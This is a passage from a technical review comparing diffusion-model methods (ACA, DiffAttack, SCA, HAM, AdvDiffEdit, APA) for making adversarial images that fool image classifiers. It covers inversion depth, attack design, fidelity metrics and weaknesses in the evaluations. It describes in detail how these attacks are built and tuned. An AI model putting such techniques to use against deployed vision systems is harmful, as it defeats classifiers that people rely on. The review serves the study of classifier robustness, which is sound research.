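The limit $\kappa$ resembles the 8/255 limit of a pixel attack, but it applies to the latent before denoising. Denoising can shrink one pattern of changes and amplify another, so the limit on $\delta$, unlike a pixel limit, does not guarantee that every pixel in the finished picture changes by no more than a stated amount.

Two changes to $z_T$ can have the same $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ norms but different effects on the picture. SCA lets each entry change by at most 0.1, which is small compared with the entries' standard deviation of about 1. If a random half of the entries in one channel rise by 0.1 and the rest fall by 0.1, the result is hard to tell from slightly different noise. If all 4,096 entries rise by 0.1, their average also rises by 0.1. That is more than six times the average's standard deviation in pure noise, 0.016, so a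 well-trained network will treat the shift as part of the picture. With the multiplier of 13.3 from the idealised case, the channel's average in the clean latent rises by 1.3. Stable Diffusion scales its clean latents to a standard deviation of about 1, so this could visibly change the brightness or colour of the whole picture.

Pan and colleagues also observe that small changes to the latent can alter a picture considerably. In one of their examples, the original shows a woman sitting in a sled beside a standing man, but ACA's version omits the woman. They blame approximate inversion, which makes it hard to find the latent that matches the photograph. Exact inversion would correct the starting point, but denoising would still amplify broad changes to the latent. An attacker therefore has to choose $\kappa$ by looking at the results.

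### Changing the latent or the prompt

Image editors usually change the prompt, and an attacker could do the same by optimising its embedding. Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues don't do this because the prompt's embedding preserves the picture's meaning. They also leave the empty-prompt embeddings unchanged, since these keep the reconstruction accurate. Pan and colleagues add that text is discrete, which makes smooth changes difficult, though this applies more to words than to embeddings, which are continuous.

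Jianqi Chen and colleagues tested optimising the prompt instead of the latent. They inverted each photograph with the classifier's most likely label as the prompt, then replaced that prompt with the second most likely label. They adjusted the new prompt's embedding to make the surrogate, Inception-v3, choose that second label.

Both versions fooled Inception-v3 about equally well. Its accuracy fell from 80.5% on clean photographs to 13.4% when the attack changed the prompt and 13.9% when it changed the latent. The latent attack worked better on the ten other classifiers. Their average accuracy fell from about 90% on clean photographs to 80.1% with the prompt attack and 65.4% with the latent attack. Jianqi Chen and colleagues think that a prompt acts at the level of meaning and gives little control over local areas of the picture.

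The prompt attack also left out the attention loss, which was meant to improve transfer, though removing that loss from the latent attack raises the other classifiers' accuracy by only about one point. The prompt attack also aimed at a particular wrong label, which tends to weaken transfer. In a separate trial, aiming the latent attack at the second most likely label raised the other classifiers' accuracy from 65.4% to 70.4%. Together, these two differences might explain about 6 points of the 15-point gap between the attacks.

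The prompt attack also changed the pictures less, with an FID of 58.8, compared with 62.3 for the latent attack and 57.8 for the untouched photographs. A smaller change would itself make transfer less likely, so a fairer test would compare the two attacks at the same degree of visible change.

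## Which denoising step to change

An attacker also has to decide which latent to change. ACA changes $z_T$, the noisiest one, while DiffAttack changes one that is only about a quarter of the way from the clean picture to noise. The choice matters because different features of a picture form at different noise levels.

### Layout first, texture last

A diffusion model builds an image from coarse to fine. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) studied this in Stable Diffusion with 50 denoising steps. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that separate another network's internal activity into recognisable concepts. From the activity during the first step, they could predict roughly where each object would appear, even though the model's estimate of the picture showed nothing recognisable at that point.

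They then altered the activity at the start, middle and end of the run. At the start they could, for example, confine the apples in a picture to one quarter of it. Halfway through, they could no longer move objects but could still change the style, and near the end they could change only minor texture. *DreamWalk* (2024), which blends a content prompt with a style prompt, found a similar pattern. Style guidance that starts late adds subtle effects such as a smooth oil-paint texture and hardly affects the layout, while guidance that starts early changes the layout more.

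The idealised case used earlier for ACA's gradient helps explain this order. In that case, each pattern in the clean latent varies between pictures with standard deviation $s$, and it stands out from the noise once $s$ exceeds $r_t$, the ratio of noise to picture. An even shift of a whole channel, with $s=32$, already stands out at the noisiest level, where $r_t$ is about 14.5. A pattern with $s=1$ stands out once about 35% of Stable Diffusion's noise schedule remains, and fine grain with $s=0.1$ does so only in the last 1% or so.

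Tinaz and colleagues changed the network's activity while it generated new images, rather than changing the inverted latent of a photograph. Staniszewski and colleagues found that inverted latents still contain a faint outline of the photograph, so a small change to the latent may disturb the layout less than the Tinaz experiments suggest.

### Inversion runs in the opposite order

"Early" and "late" are easy to confuse because inversion starts at the clean picture and denoising ends there. In the timeline below, which is for a 20-step sampler, inversion runs from left to right and denoising from right to left. The boundaries between the stages are approximate.

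| | Nearly clean | Middle | Nearly pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents | $z_0$ to $z_5$ | $z_5$ to $z_{15}$ | $z_{15}$ to $z_{20}$ |
| Inversion → | Steps 1–5 | Steps 6–15 | Steps 16–20 |
| Denoising ← | Steps 16–20 | Steps 6–15 | Steps 1–5 |
| What can still change | Mostly texture | Style, and less and less of the layout | Layout and the main objects |

DiffAttack runs the first five inversion steps and changes the resulting latent, $z_5$. The changed latent then passes through only the last five denoising steps, 16 to 20. ACA runs all 50 of its inversion steps, so its changed latent passes through every denoising step.

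### Why depth is a trade-off

A change at an early denoising step can alter what the picture shows, and every later step builds on it. A change at a late step preserves most of the picture but limits how much the attacker can alter. Jianqi Chen and colleagues write in their DiffAttack paper that deep inversion risks serious distortion, while shallow inversion keeps so much of the original picture in the latent that there is little room for an attack.

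The table gives a sense of scale using the idealised case on Stable Diffusion's schedule. It shows how much of the clean latent and how much noise a latent contains at each depth. The last two columns give the factor by which denoising from that depth to the clean latent multiplies a small change.

| Inversion depth | Strength of the picture | Strength of the noise | Factor for an even shift | Factor for fine grain |
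|---|---|---|---|---|
| One twentieth | 0.98 | 0.22 | 1.0 | 0.42 |
| One quarter | 0.82 | 0.57 | 1.2 | 0.17 |
| One half | 0.53 | 0.85 | 1.9 | 0.12 |
| Full | 0.07 | 1.00 | 13.3 | 0.10 |

A uniform shift of 0.1 grows to only 0.12 when applied at a quarter of the full depth, but to 1.3 when applied to the noisiest latent. The same limit on how far each latent entry may move is therefore far stricter at DiffAttack's depth than at ACA's. Denoising also removes less grain when it starts very close to the clean picture, so the attack begins to resemble a pixel attack.

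Real models can be more sensitive than this example, in which a small change always has a proportionate effect. A real picture may end up showing one object or another, and a slight change at the point where the two possibilities diverge can change which one appears.

### DiffAttack's test of inversion depth

FID fell from 97.9 to 66.7 when Jianqi Chen and colleagues inverted 5 of DiffAttack's 20 steps instead of 10. The untouched photographs score 57.8, so halving the depth cut the excess over that baseline from 40 points to 9. Penalising changes in the generator's self-attention maps and fitting the empty-prompt embeddings had a much smaller effect, lowering the score only to 62.3.

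Part of the difference probably comes from inversion. Neither version used the fitted embeddings, and both inverted at a guidance scale of 0 but denoised at 2.5. The picture would therefore have drifted even without an attack, and more over ten steps than over five. A fairer test would also measure the FID of pictures regenerated from unaltered latents at each depth.

Another trial kept the standard attack's five inversion steps but cut the total from 20 to 10, which again took the image halfway to noise. Jianqi Chen and colleagues left the scores out of their graph because the image quality was poor and the structure had changed completely. The number of inverted steps was unchanged, so the greater depth probably caused the damage, though the steps were also coarser.

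Deeper inversion seems to make the attack stronger. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, the ten other classifiers labelled 38.2% of DiffAttack's pictures correctly on average. When Jianqi Chen and colleagues removed the controls on structure, that figure fell to 25.5%, while FID rose from 63.9 to 96.2. They count shallow inversion among these controls, and the FID is close to the 97.9 from the ten-step test, so the unrestricted version probably inverted ten steps too. A combination of three pixel attacks with the same surrogate reduced average accuracy to 26.2%, with an FID of 104.5. The unrestricted version of DiffAttack is therefore barely stronger than the pixel attacks, and it loses most of DiffAttack's advantage in image quality.

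*A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) also inverts the image for only a few steps before changing the latent. Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues chose the noisiest latent for ACA because it, rather than the text embeddings, holds most of the picture's information. That is a good reason to change a latent rather than the text embeddings, but it doesn't show that the noisiest latent is better to change than a cleaner one.

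### Changing the latent at every step

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation*, argue against changing only one latent, whatever its depth. They say that such an attack changes the image once and then leaves it in "free-fall", so small errors build up over the remaining steps. To show this, they compared the network's noise predictions on the clean and attacked paths. The predictions drifted apart under single-step attacks and stayed closer under their own method, Hierarchical Attacks with Manifold Awareness (HAM).

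The metaphor overstates the problem. DiffAttack's gradient passes through all the remaining steps, so each update accounts for their effect on the final image. In the idealised limit of very small steps, each clean latent also corresponds to exactly one noisy latent, so a single change to $z_T$ could in principle produce any image that changes at several steps could. That single change might have to be much larger, however. Denoising shrinks fine grain added at $z_T$ to a tenth of its size, and grain added near the end to less than half. An attack that changes the latent at several steps can add each kind of detail at the step where it survives best.

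HAM first inverts the photograph without a prompt and stores the latent at every level as a reference, $z_t^*$. It uses a schedule of 30 steps and starts the attack at level 12. At each level from 12 down to 1, it does the following:

1. It denoises the current latent all the way to a picture, computes the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to that latent, and adds momentum from the previous levels.
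2. It removes the part of the gradient that points along the predicted noise, and moves every entry of the latent by $s_t$ in the direction given by the sign of what remains.
3. It shifts and rescales each channel so that its mean and standard deviation match those of $z_t^*$.
4. It takes one denoising step to the next level, with the network's self-attention applied twice in place of the layers that read the prompt.

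The step size shrinks with the noise:

$$s_t=s_{12}\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_{12}}},\qquad s_{12}=0.035 .$$

On Stable Diffusion's schedule, it falls to about 0.008 at the last level. The method computes only one gradient per level. The trial runs need $12+11+\dots+1=78$ denoising steps, compared with the 150 guided steps in DiffAttack's 30 rounds. Wang and colleagues report that the method takes 21.6 seconds per picture, while DiffAttack takes 29.9 and ACA takes over 200.

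The third operation counters the even shift in the example above. HAM resets each channel's average before the next denoising step can amplify any change the gradient made to it. This reset would not remove a gradual change from one side of the picture to the other, because such a change doesn't affect the average.

The second operation removes only one direction out of thousands, and taking the sign afterwards generally brings some of that direction back. It therefore does less than Wang and colleagues claim when they describe it as keeping the change within the "tangent space", the directions that lead from one realistic latent to another.

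Wang and colleagues tested the three diffusion attacks on the same 1,000-photograph benchmark. The error rate below is the average over nine classifiers that the attacker did not use.

| Surrogate | Attack | Error rate (%) | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ACA | 63.9 | 71.2 | 0.725 |
| ResNet-50 | DiffAttack | 60.4 | 62.9 | 0.237 |
| ResNet-50 | HAM | 66.6 | 61.9 | 0.197 |
| Inception-v3 | ACA | 62.3 | 70.3 | 0.713 |
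| Inception-v3 | DiffAttack | 34.5 | 62.2 | 0.219 |
| Inception-v3 | HAM | 56.1 | 64.7 | 0.204 |

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, HAM fools the other classifiers most often and has the best FID and LPIPS. With Inception-v3, HAM still has the best LPIPS, but ACA fools the other classifiers more often and DiffAttack has a better FID.

It's unclear how much of this comes from changing several steps. Wang and colleagues built their method up part by part, starting with a version that changed several steps but used ordinary prompt guidance. That version's FID was 69.7, well above DiffAttack's 62.9. Replacing the prompt layers with the second round of self-attention lowered FID to 62.9 but didn't improve transfer by itself. The better image quality therefore comes more from the change in guidance than from the extra steps. The comparison doesn't include a single-step attack with the same self-attention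 and channel matching, which would show what the extra steps add.

Wang and colleagues also describe HAM as refining the latent throughout the generation process, but it starts at level 12 of 30, so it skips the first 18 denoising steps, in which most of the layout forms. They chose a later start to concentrate on finer details and save computation. HAM is therefore similar to DiffAttack in depth. It starts somewhat deeper, 40% of the way to noise instead of 25%, but both skip the earliest steps.

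### Searching with yes-or-no answers

All these attacks need a gradient from a surrogate. AdvDiffEdit, which Wang and Cullina (2026) present in *Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models*, needs only a yes-or-no signal of whether the classifier has made a mistake. It follows the editing method SDEdit, adding random noise to the clean latent and then denoising it, so it doesn't need inversion either. The strength $t$ is the fraction of the noise schedule that this covers, so it can be compared with inversion depth.

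Each pass begins with up to 50 random draws of noise. Denoising each one fully would be slow, so the program decodes the one-step estimate $\hat z_0$ and runs the classifier on the result. It keeps the first draw whose decoded picture is misclassified. It then tries small random changes to that noise, accepting a change only if the picture is still misclassified and moves closer to the original. Finally, it denoises the chosen latent in full. If the finished picture is still misclassified, the search ends. Otherwise, another pass starts from that picture at a lower strength. If none of the draws works, the program raises the strength and lowers the guidance scale.

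An error should be more likely to survive at lower strengths, because fewer steps separate the quick estimate from the finished picture. Wang and Cullina offer an informal proof, but it assumes that the gap between the estimate and the finished picture narrows at lower strengths, without measuring that gap.

They also varied the greatest strength the search could use:

| Greatest strength | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
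|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success without refinement (%) | 5.6 | 35.5 | 75.4 | 97.3 |
| Success with about 1,000 refinement queries (%) | 5.4 | 30.7 | 72.4 | 93.7 |

At a strength of 0.3 the attack achieves almost nothing, since good classifiers mislabel about the same share of untouched photographs. The attack needs a strength between 0.4 and 0.5 for about 40% of the pictures, and more than 0.5 for about a quarter.

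These results don't fit well with the description of the method as a coarse-to-fine search. Wang and Cullina say the search starts at a default strength of 0.3 and reduces it from there. If the search only reduced the strength, the attack would nearly always fail. Their transfer tests allow strengths up to 0.6, so for most pictures the search must first have increased the strength, and with it the depth.

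We would expect repeated random tries to produce this steep rise in success. If 0.1% of random redrawings fool the classifier, 50 tries have about a 5% chance of finding one. The chance is 39% if 1% of redrawings fool it, and 92% if 5% do. A modest increase in how often redrawing goes wrong can therefore make a search that usually fails usually succeed. Searching this way also means that AdvDiffEdit partly selects pictures the generator happened to redraw badly. At a strength of 0.5 the noise outweighs the picture, so the model has to invent much of the fine detail.

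With ResNet-50 as the target, AdvDiffEdit succeeded on 96.8% of pictures, using about 1,000 queries and 24 seconds per picture. The resulting pictures fooled three other classifiers 59.5% of the time on average, compared with 61.7% for DiffAttack and 55.4% for ACA, which both use gradients. AdvDiffEdit's FID was 68.2, against 62.2 for DiffAttack and 63.4 for ACA. HopSkipJumpAttack, a pixel attack that also uses only the predicted label, transferred 7.1% of the time after 5,000 queries and had an FID of 115. Its LPIPS was 0.043, against 0.144 for AdvDiffEdit, so its pictures were closer to their originals by that measure, despite their visible grain.

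DiffAttack succeeds at a depth of about 0.25, where AdvDiffEdit's random search almost never succeeds. Wang and Cullina suggest that gradient methods work at this depth by exploiting imperceptible fine noise. That explanation is doubtful for DiffAttack, because fine noise fitted to one classifier usually transfers badly to others, and DiffAttack's images transfer slightly better than Wang and Cullina's. A simpler explanation is that a gradient can find rare directions that 50 random draws miss. The depth an attack needs therefore depends partly on how much the attacker can learn from the classifier.

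### When to start early

If the result has to pass for the original photograph, changing the noisiest latent is hard to justify. In tests by Jianqi Chen and colleagues, DiffAttack reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, the surrogate model, from 92.7% to 3.7% at a quarter of the full depth, so more depth can add little there. It may help against other classifiers, but much of that gain could come from damage to the picture.

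Changing an early step makes sense when staying close to the original photograph matters less. For example, someone testing a classifier may want a balloon in new colours against a different sky, and use the photograph mainly for its label. A person then has to check that the label is still correct. Neither HAM nor AdvDiffEdit includes this check, and AdvDiffEdit needs it more because of the strengths it uses. Starting early is also safer if something else preserves the picture, as the stored noise maps do in the attack by Pan and colleagues. An attacker who gets only yes-or-no answers from the classifier may have to start earlier.

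The published comparisons don't show exactly how much full inversion reduces closeness to the original image, because ACA and DiffAttack differ in guidance scale, gradient and picture size as well as inversion depth. Measurements of the same attack also conflict. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ACA's LPIPS is 0.725 according to Wang and colleagues and 0.137 according to Wang and Cullina. ACA's LPIPS is three times DiffAttack's in the first paper, while the two are almost equal in the second.

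The best depth also varies between photographs. Jianqi Chen and colleagues say they reduce it when a picture comes out too distorted, and Wang and Cullina aim for the lowest strength that still causes an error. A sensible procedure would start at a shallow depth and go deeper only for pictures where the attack fails.

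## Keeping content and style close to the original

A picture's content is made up of the objects in it, their exact kind and their positions. Style covers the colours, textures and rendering, such as crisp or painterly. Unrestricted attacks are mostly designed to preserve content but allow some freedom in style, as in ACA's image of a hot-air balloon under a recoloured sky.

The line between content and style isn't sharp. Many ImageNet classes are breeds or species that differ mainly in coat or plumage, so a new texture that would be harmless on a wall can turn a dog into a different breed.

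| Measure | Responds mostly to | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM | Layout and edges | Recolouring that keeps the pattern of light and dark |
| PSNR | Pixel values, including colour | Whether a change affects the meaning |
| LPIPS | Shape and texture together | Which of the two has changed |
| CLIP similarity | The kinds of object and scene | Positions, numbers and small details |

None of these measures isolates style, but comparing them helps separate changes in colour from changes in structure. Pan and colleagues report an SSIM of 0.94 for ColorFool, which recolours parts of a photograph, but a PSNR of only 9.8 dB, equivalent to a root-mean-square error of about 83 levels out of 255. ColorFool therefore kept most of the structure while changing the colours substantially. ACA has a similar PSNR, 11.0 dB, but an SSIM of 0.51, so it changed more than the colours.

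### DiffAttack's two attention losses

DiffAttack controls the picture through the generator's attention maps. A self-attention map records how strongly the network relates each region of the latent to every other region. The parts of a balloon relate to one another whether the balloon is red or blue, so the map reflects layout more than colour. Jianqi Chen and colleagues denoise an unaltered copy of the inverted latent alongside the altered one and penalise the difference between their maps at every step:

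$$\mathcal L_{\text{structure}}=\|S_t-S_t^{\text{fix}}\|_2^2 .$$

The other loss works against the content. It uses the cross-attention between the picture and its prompt, here the name of the photograph's class. In an ordinary reconstruction, the map for "balloon" has high values where the balloon is. DiffAttack averages these maps over the denoising steps and minimises the variance of the result, $\bar A$, across the picture:

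$$\mathcal L_{\text{transfer}}=\operatorname{Var}\big(\bar A(z_t,\mathcal C)\big).$$

A map with the four values 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has a variance of 0.0675. If all four values are equal, the variance is zero, and the network no longer connects the word with any particular place. The attack therefore misleads the generator too, which should help the attack transfer.

The attack minimises a weighted sum of the three terms:

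$$-10\,\mathcal L_{\text{ce}}+10{,}000\,\mathcal L_{\text{transfer}}+100\,\mathcal L_{\text{structure}},$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{ce}}$ is the classifier's cross-entropy. The weights don't show which term matters most, because the terms have very different scales.

The self-attention and cross-attention losses can be used together because the first concerns how image regions relate to each other and the second concerns how those regions relate to a word. But neither ensures that the object keeps its identity. A husky and a wolf in the same pose could have nearly the same self-attention map, and the cross-attention loss is lower when the network can't locate the husky. If the attack does this by making the dog harder to recognise, people may also struggle to recognise it.

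With five steps inverted, adding the self-attention loss lowered FID from 66.7 to 63.5, about a third of the way to the untouched photographs' score. Jianqi Chen and colleagues also show that this loss improves texture. But the FID result is only weak evidence that each picture kept its own layout. The cross-attention loss lowered the average accuracy of unseen classifiers by only about one point. That test doesn't include FID, so we can't tell how much fidelity was lost for this small gain.

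### Penalising distance from the original

ACA uses a simpler constraint, a penalty on the mean squared difference between the new clean latent and the original one. Researchers often call this a pixel-distance term, although it compares latents. Pan and colleagues dropped it from SCA, partly because they doubt that numerical closeness preserves meaning. Their doubt is justified, since replacing the sky changes more numbers than removing a small figure in the distance, even though the figure may matter more to what the image means.

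However, their evidence that the term has little effect is weak. They cite the ACA paper, but its ablations cover only momentum and the treatment of out-of-range pixels. They also cite their own ablation study, but it covers only the gradient estimate and the captions.

A simpler explanation is that ACA gives the term too little weight (0.1). Stable Diffusion's clean latents have a standard deviation of about 1, so two unrelated latents have a mean squared difference of about 2. An attack that replaced the whole picture would therefore incur a penalty of about 0.2. Lowering the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to 0.1 raises the cross-entropy by 2.2, eleven times as much.

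*Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* proposes a two-stage method, APA, and compares it with a one-stage version that maximises the attack's reward minus $\lambda\|z_0-\bar z_0\|_2$, where $\bar z_0$ is the new clean latent. As $\lambda$ rose, SSIM rose and the attack succeeded less often. A heavy enough distance penalty can therefore preserve structure, but it weakens the attack. SSIM can't show whether the penalty also preserves meaning.

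### Detailed captions

SCA instead relies on a better description of the photograph, several sentences long, written by the multimodal language model LLaVA-NeXT. ACA takes its prompts from BLIP-2, a captioning model that writes short phrases. Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues suggest that poor captions may explain why ACA sometimes changes the main object.

Pan and colleagues compared captions from BLIP-2 and LLaVA-NeXT for a photograph of a cup of coffee. BLIP-2 mentioned only the cup and the heart-shaped design in the foam. LLaVA-NeXT also described the white saucer, the silver spoon and the floral tablecloth. The attacked picture differed substantially from the photograph with the short caption, but much less with the long one.

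Pan and colleagues also tried the attack with no prompt. The output was almost identical to the photograph, and the attack failed. They suggest that the semantic constraint was too strong, which is odd when the text supplied no constraint. Perhaps the stored noise maps kept the output close to the photograph and, without a prompt, there was no guidance to magnify the small change to the latent. If so, the caption in SCA both allows the image to change and limits how it can change.

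The published comparison uses a single photograph and includes no measurements, though Pan and colleagues say that further experiments confirmed the benefit of richer captions. SCA also differs from ACA in its inversion, sampler, gradient and loss, so its higher similarity scores can't be attributed to the captions alone.

A caption can name a silver spoon but can't specify its exact shape or position. Stable Diffusion's text encoder also accepts at most 77 tokens (words or parts of words), and the 68-word coffee caption already roughly fills that limit.

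### Fitting the generator to one photograph

Preference alignment usually means tuning a generator to produce what people like, such as attractive pictures that match their prompts. APA applies the idea to an attacker, who wants the picture to stay the same and the classifier to fail. The APA team argue that these aims conflict, and that optimising them together encourages reward hacking, in which the search raises the attack's reward by ruining the picture. They therefore pursue the aims one after the other.

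The first stage fits the generator to the photograph with LoRA, a method that leaves the network's weights fixed and trains a small set of additions to them, $\Delta\theta$. Ideally, the training would maximise the similarity between the photograph and the finished picture, but every update would then require a full denoising run. APA uses a cheaper reward:

$$R_s(\Delta\theta)=-\,\mathbb E_{t,\varepsilon}\big\|\varepsilon-\epsilon_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(z_t,t,\mathcal C)\big\|^2 .$$

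This is the ordinary training objective of a diffusion model with its sign reversed, except that every noisy latent $z_t$ comes from the same photograph. The network learns to recover that photograph from noisy versions of it. In the APA team's examples, small random or adversarial changes to $z_T$ distort the picture much less after this tuning.

The idealised case from the discussion of ACA's gradient suggests why. There, denoising amplified a uniform shift of a channel by a factor of 13.3 because the channel's average varies widely between photographs. A network tuned to one photograph models far less variation. If the spread fell to a tenth of its size, the factor would fall to about 3.1.

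The second stage keeps the tuned network fixed and searches for a latent whose image the surrogate misclassifies. In this stage, APA can let each entry of the latent move up to 0.4 from its starting value, compared with 0.1 in ACA. APA also adds the classifier's gradient to the noise prediction during the last ten denoising steps. Using more of these guided steps made the attack stronger but the images worse.

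The table shows the results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The last column is the average error rate of the nine other classifiers.

| Version | SSIM | LPIPS | CLIP similarity | Error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACA | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 59.5 |
| APA, ACA's constant as gradient | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 75.3 |
| APA, exact gradient | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 88.0 |
| APA, changing the prompt embedding | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 62.1 |

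All three versions of APA stay closer to the original than ACA and fool the other classifiers more often. Pictures redrawn after the first stage alone had an SSIM of 0.85 and caused errors 7.6% of the time, so the version that changes the prompt loses very little structure beyond what is lost in redrawing. It doesn't change the latent, which holds the layout. DiffAttack's trial with prompts also produced a weaker attack that changed the pictures less.

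APA kept more structure than the one-stage version at the same attack strength, but it is less clear that separating the two stages caused this. The one-stage version also lacked the LoRA tuning, which may explain the difference instead. A fairer comparison would be with a method that tunes the generator first and then includes the distance penalty in the attack.

### How close the pictures are

Pan and colleagues compared SCA with nine other attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives five of the ten.

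| Attack | SSIM | LPIPS | PSNR (dB) | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADef (shape) | 0.91 | 0.40 | 14.8 | 0.79 |
| cAdv (colour) | 0.99 | 0.27 | 20.0 | 0.84 |
| Natural Color Fool (colour) | 0.81 | 0.32 | 14.4 | 0.88 |
| ACA | 0.51 | 0.60 | 11.0 | 0.74 |
| SCA | 0.82 | 0.14 | 20.6 | 0.89 |

SCA's images are far closer to the originals than ACA's on every measure. Of the ten attacks, SCA has the best LPIPS, PSNR and CLIP similarity, but six others have a higher SSIM. SCA's PSNR corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 24 levels out of 255, three times the usual limit for a pixel attack, so its images are close to the originals in appearance rather than in pixel values.

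Most of the difference between ACA's images and the originals probably comes from the attack itself rather than from inversion. Null-text inversion, which ACA uses, reconstructed COCO photographs at about 26 dB in Miyake and colleagues' test, while ACA's attacked images reach only 11 dB. The two results come from different photographs, but a 15 dB gap is too large for that to explain.

The absolute values need caution. ADef bends a picture only slightly, yet LPIPS and CLIP similarity place it further from the original than either colour attack, which is hard to explain. ACA's LPIPS also varies widely between papers. It is 0.60 here and 0.37 in the APA paper, and the two measurements mentioned earlier were 0.725 and 0.137. The 0.137, from Wang and Cullina, is almost the same as SCA's score in the table.

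LPIPS varies with the network used to compute it and with image size, which may explain part of the spread. The APA figure deserves some extra weight because Zhaoyu Chen, the lead author of ACA, also worked on APA and presumably knew how to run ACA properly. By that figure, ACA is still less faithful to the original image than its successors, but more faithful than the SCA comparison suggests.

### Better scores than the photographs

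ACA's images score higher than the original photographs on no-reference quality models, which are networks trained on human ratings to score a picture without comparing it to another. Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues used these models to rate ACA, and Pan and colleagues used the same ones for SCA. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Pictures | NIMA-AVA | HyperIQA | MUSIQ-AVA | MUSIQ-KonIQ | TReS |
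|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched photographs | 5.15 | 0.667 | 4.07 | 52.66 | 82.01 |
| Redrawn by ACA without an attack | 5.15 | 0.672 | 4.08 | 52.55 | 81.80 |
| ACA | 5.54 | 0.691 | 4.37 | 56.08 | 85.11 |
| SCA | 5.32 | 0.691 | 4.47 | 58.62 | 82.05 |

ACA's images score higher than the untouched photographs on all five quality measures. Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues attribute this to the quality of Stable Diffusion's output, and add that some of the images used to train the quality models had been retouched. A light edit by ACA might look like retouching and so score higher.

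The second row complicates this account because redrawing a photograph with Stable Diffusion barely changed its scores, so the generator's quality alone doesn't explain the increase. The scores rose only when the attack moved the latent. The fitted embeddings may no longer keep the moved latent close to the photograph, leaving the generator to fill in more of the polished material it tends to produce. If so, a higher score would indicate that the image had drifted from the original.

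Such a score can't show fidelity, because it is calculated without the original. Suppose someone shuffled ACA's 1,000 attacked pictures, so that the balloon photograph was paired with the attacked picture of a strawberry. The average quality score would stay the same, while SSIM and LPIPS would become much worse. FID would also stay the same, since shuffling doesn't change the set of pictures. A claim that an attack preserves its originals therefore needs a measure that compares each picture with its own source.

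### Small losses and changed objects

Averages also hide failures in individual images. In one image, ACA lost the woman from the sled. Pan and colleagues show another in which ACA gave an object an abnormal structure. Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues include examples in which the main object itself changed. They describe these changes as slight modifications of the subject, but this is the most serious kind of failure for an attack on a classifier, because the subject determines the label.

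SCA's showcase includes a milder case, a coffee cup whose lettering and foam pattern changed under the attack. Pan and colleagues present it to show how little the attack disturbs the image. They are right for the label "cup", but on a road sign or a medicine packet, the lettering may be what matters, and it covers so few pixels that changing it would hardly affect the SSIM and LPIPS scores.

How serious a failure is depends on what the picture is for. A picture of a sled that has lost its passenger is still acceptable for testing a classifier, because "sled" is still the correct label, but not for passing off as the original photograph.

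### When the classifier is right

If an attack turns a husky into a wolf and the classifier answers "wolf", the classifier has made no error. Let $h(x')$ be the label that people give the attacked picture. A real success requires

$$f(x')\ne y\quad\text{and}\quad h(x')=y,$$

but the usual success rate counts every picture that meets the first condition. Suppose an attack reports 60% and people find that 15% of all the attacked pictures no longer show the original class. Some of those pictures may be among the reported successes, so the true rate lies somewhere between 45% and 60%.

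Attacks on latents are more likely than pixel noise to change which class the image shows. The optimisation can use any change that raises the classifier's loss, and if the generator can draw both huskies and wolves, an obvious one is to turn a husky into a wolf. ImageNet has many similar classes, so a small change can be enough. Some images will fall between two classes, and people will disagree about their labels. The classifier's answer on these isn't clearly right, but it isn't a mistake that a person would avoid either.

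Similarity scores can't establish whether an image still shows the same class, because a small change to a dog's muzzle can change its breed while a completely new background does not. CLIP similarity comes closest to measuring meaning, but CLIP is itself a neural network, and an attack that transfers to other classifiers may mislead it too. By SSIM and LPIPS, APA kept more of the picture with the exact gradient than with the constant, but its CLIP similarity was lower, at 0.83 against 0.86. The exact gradient may have changed the meaning more or fooled CLIP more, and we can't tell which from the scores.

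### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image starts from almost the same optimisation as an adversarial one, but its purpose is to explain a classifier by showing what would have to change in the image to change the prediction. For a photograph labelled as one species of gull, a counterfactual might alter the colour of the bill until the classifier predicts another species. The objective again combines a distance from the original with a loss for the new label, and a diffusion model keeps the result realistic.

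Counterfactual explanations and adversarial images differ in what a viewer should notice. An explanation needs a visible change with a clear meaning, so the counterfactual has worked if people agree that the bird now belongs to the second species. The same picture would fail as an attack, because an adversarial image should leave people's answer unchanged, and ideally they notice nothing. Methods for making counterfactuals therefore try to suppress adversarial changes, much as DOODL does.

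An image can be both adversarial and explanatory. If only the water behind a gull changes and the classifier still switches species, the image is adversarial, and it also shows that the classifier relies on the background. If a paper reports only $f(x')\ne y$, readers can't tell whether its images are adversarial, explanatory or both.

### Asking people

Only people can supply $h(x')$, but the main fidelity comparisons for DiffAttack, ACA, SCA and APA rely on automatic scores and selected examples. The APA team acknowledge that numbers can't fully measure visual consistency, but they address this only by providing images for the reader to inspect.

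The study by Fazlija and colleagues, whose definition none of the tested attacks met, is the useful exception. It separates whether people still give the picture its original label from how modified they think it looks, which the automatic scores mix together.

That test still doesn't measure how close an image is to its original. ACA's balloon under its new sky could look entirely unmodified to someone who has never seen the original photograph. To measure closeness, a study would have to ask people to label the attacked picture alone, then show them both pictures side by side and ask what differs. The labelling should come first because a person who has just seen the husky is more likely to call the altered animal a husky too.

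## Success against unseen classifiers and defences

Published success rates for diffusion attacks may include images whose correct label the attack has changed. The rates also come mostly from tests on classifiers that were already several years old in 2023.

### DiffAttack on eleven classifiers

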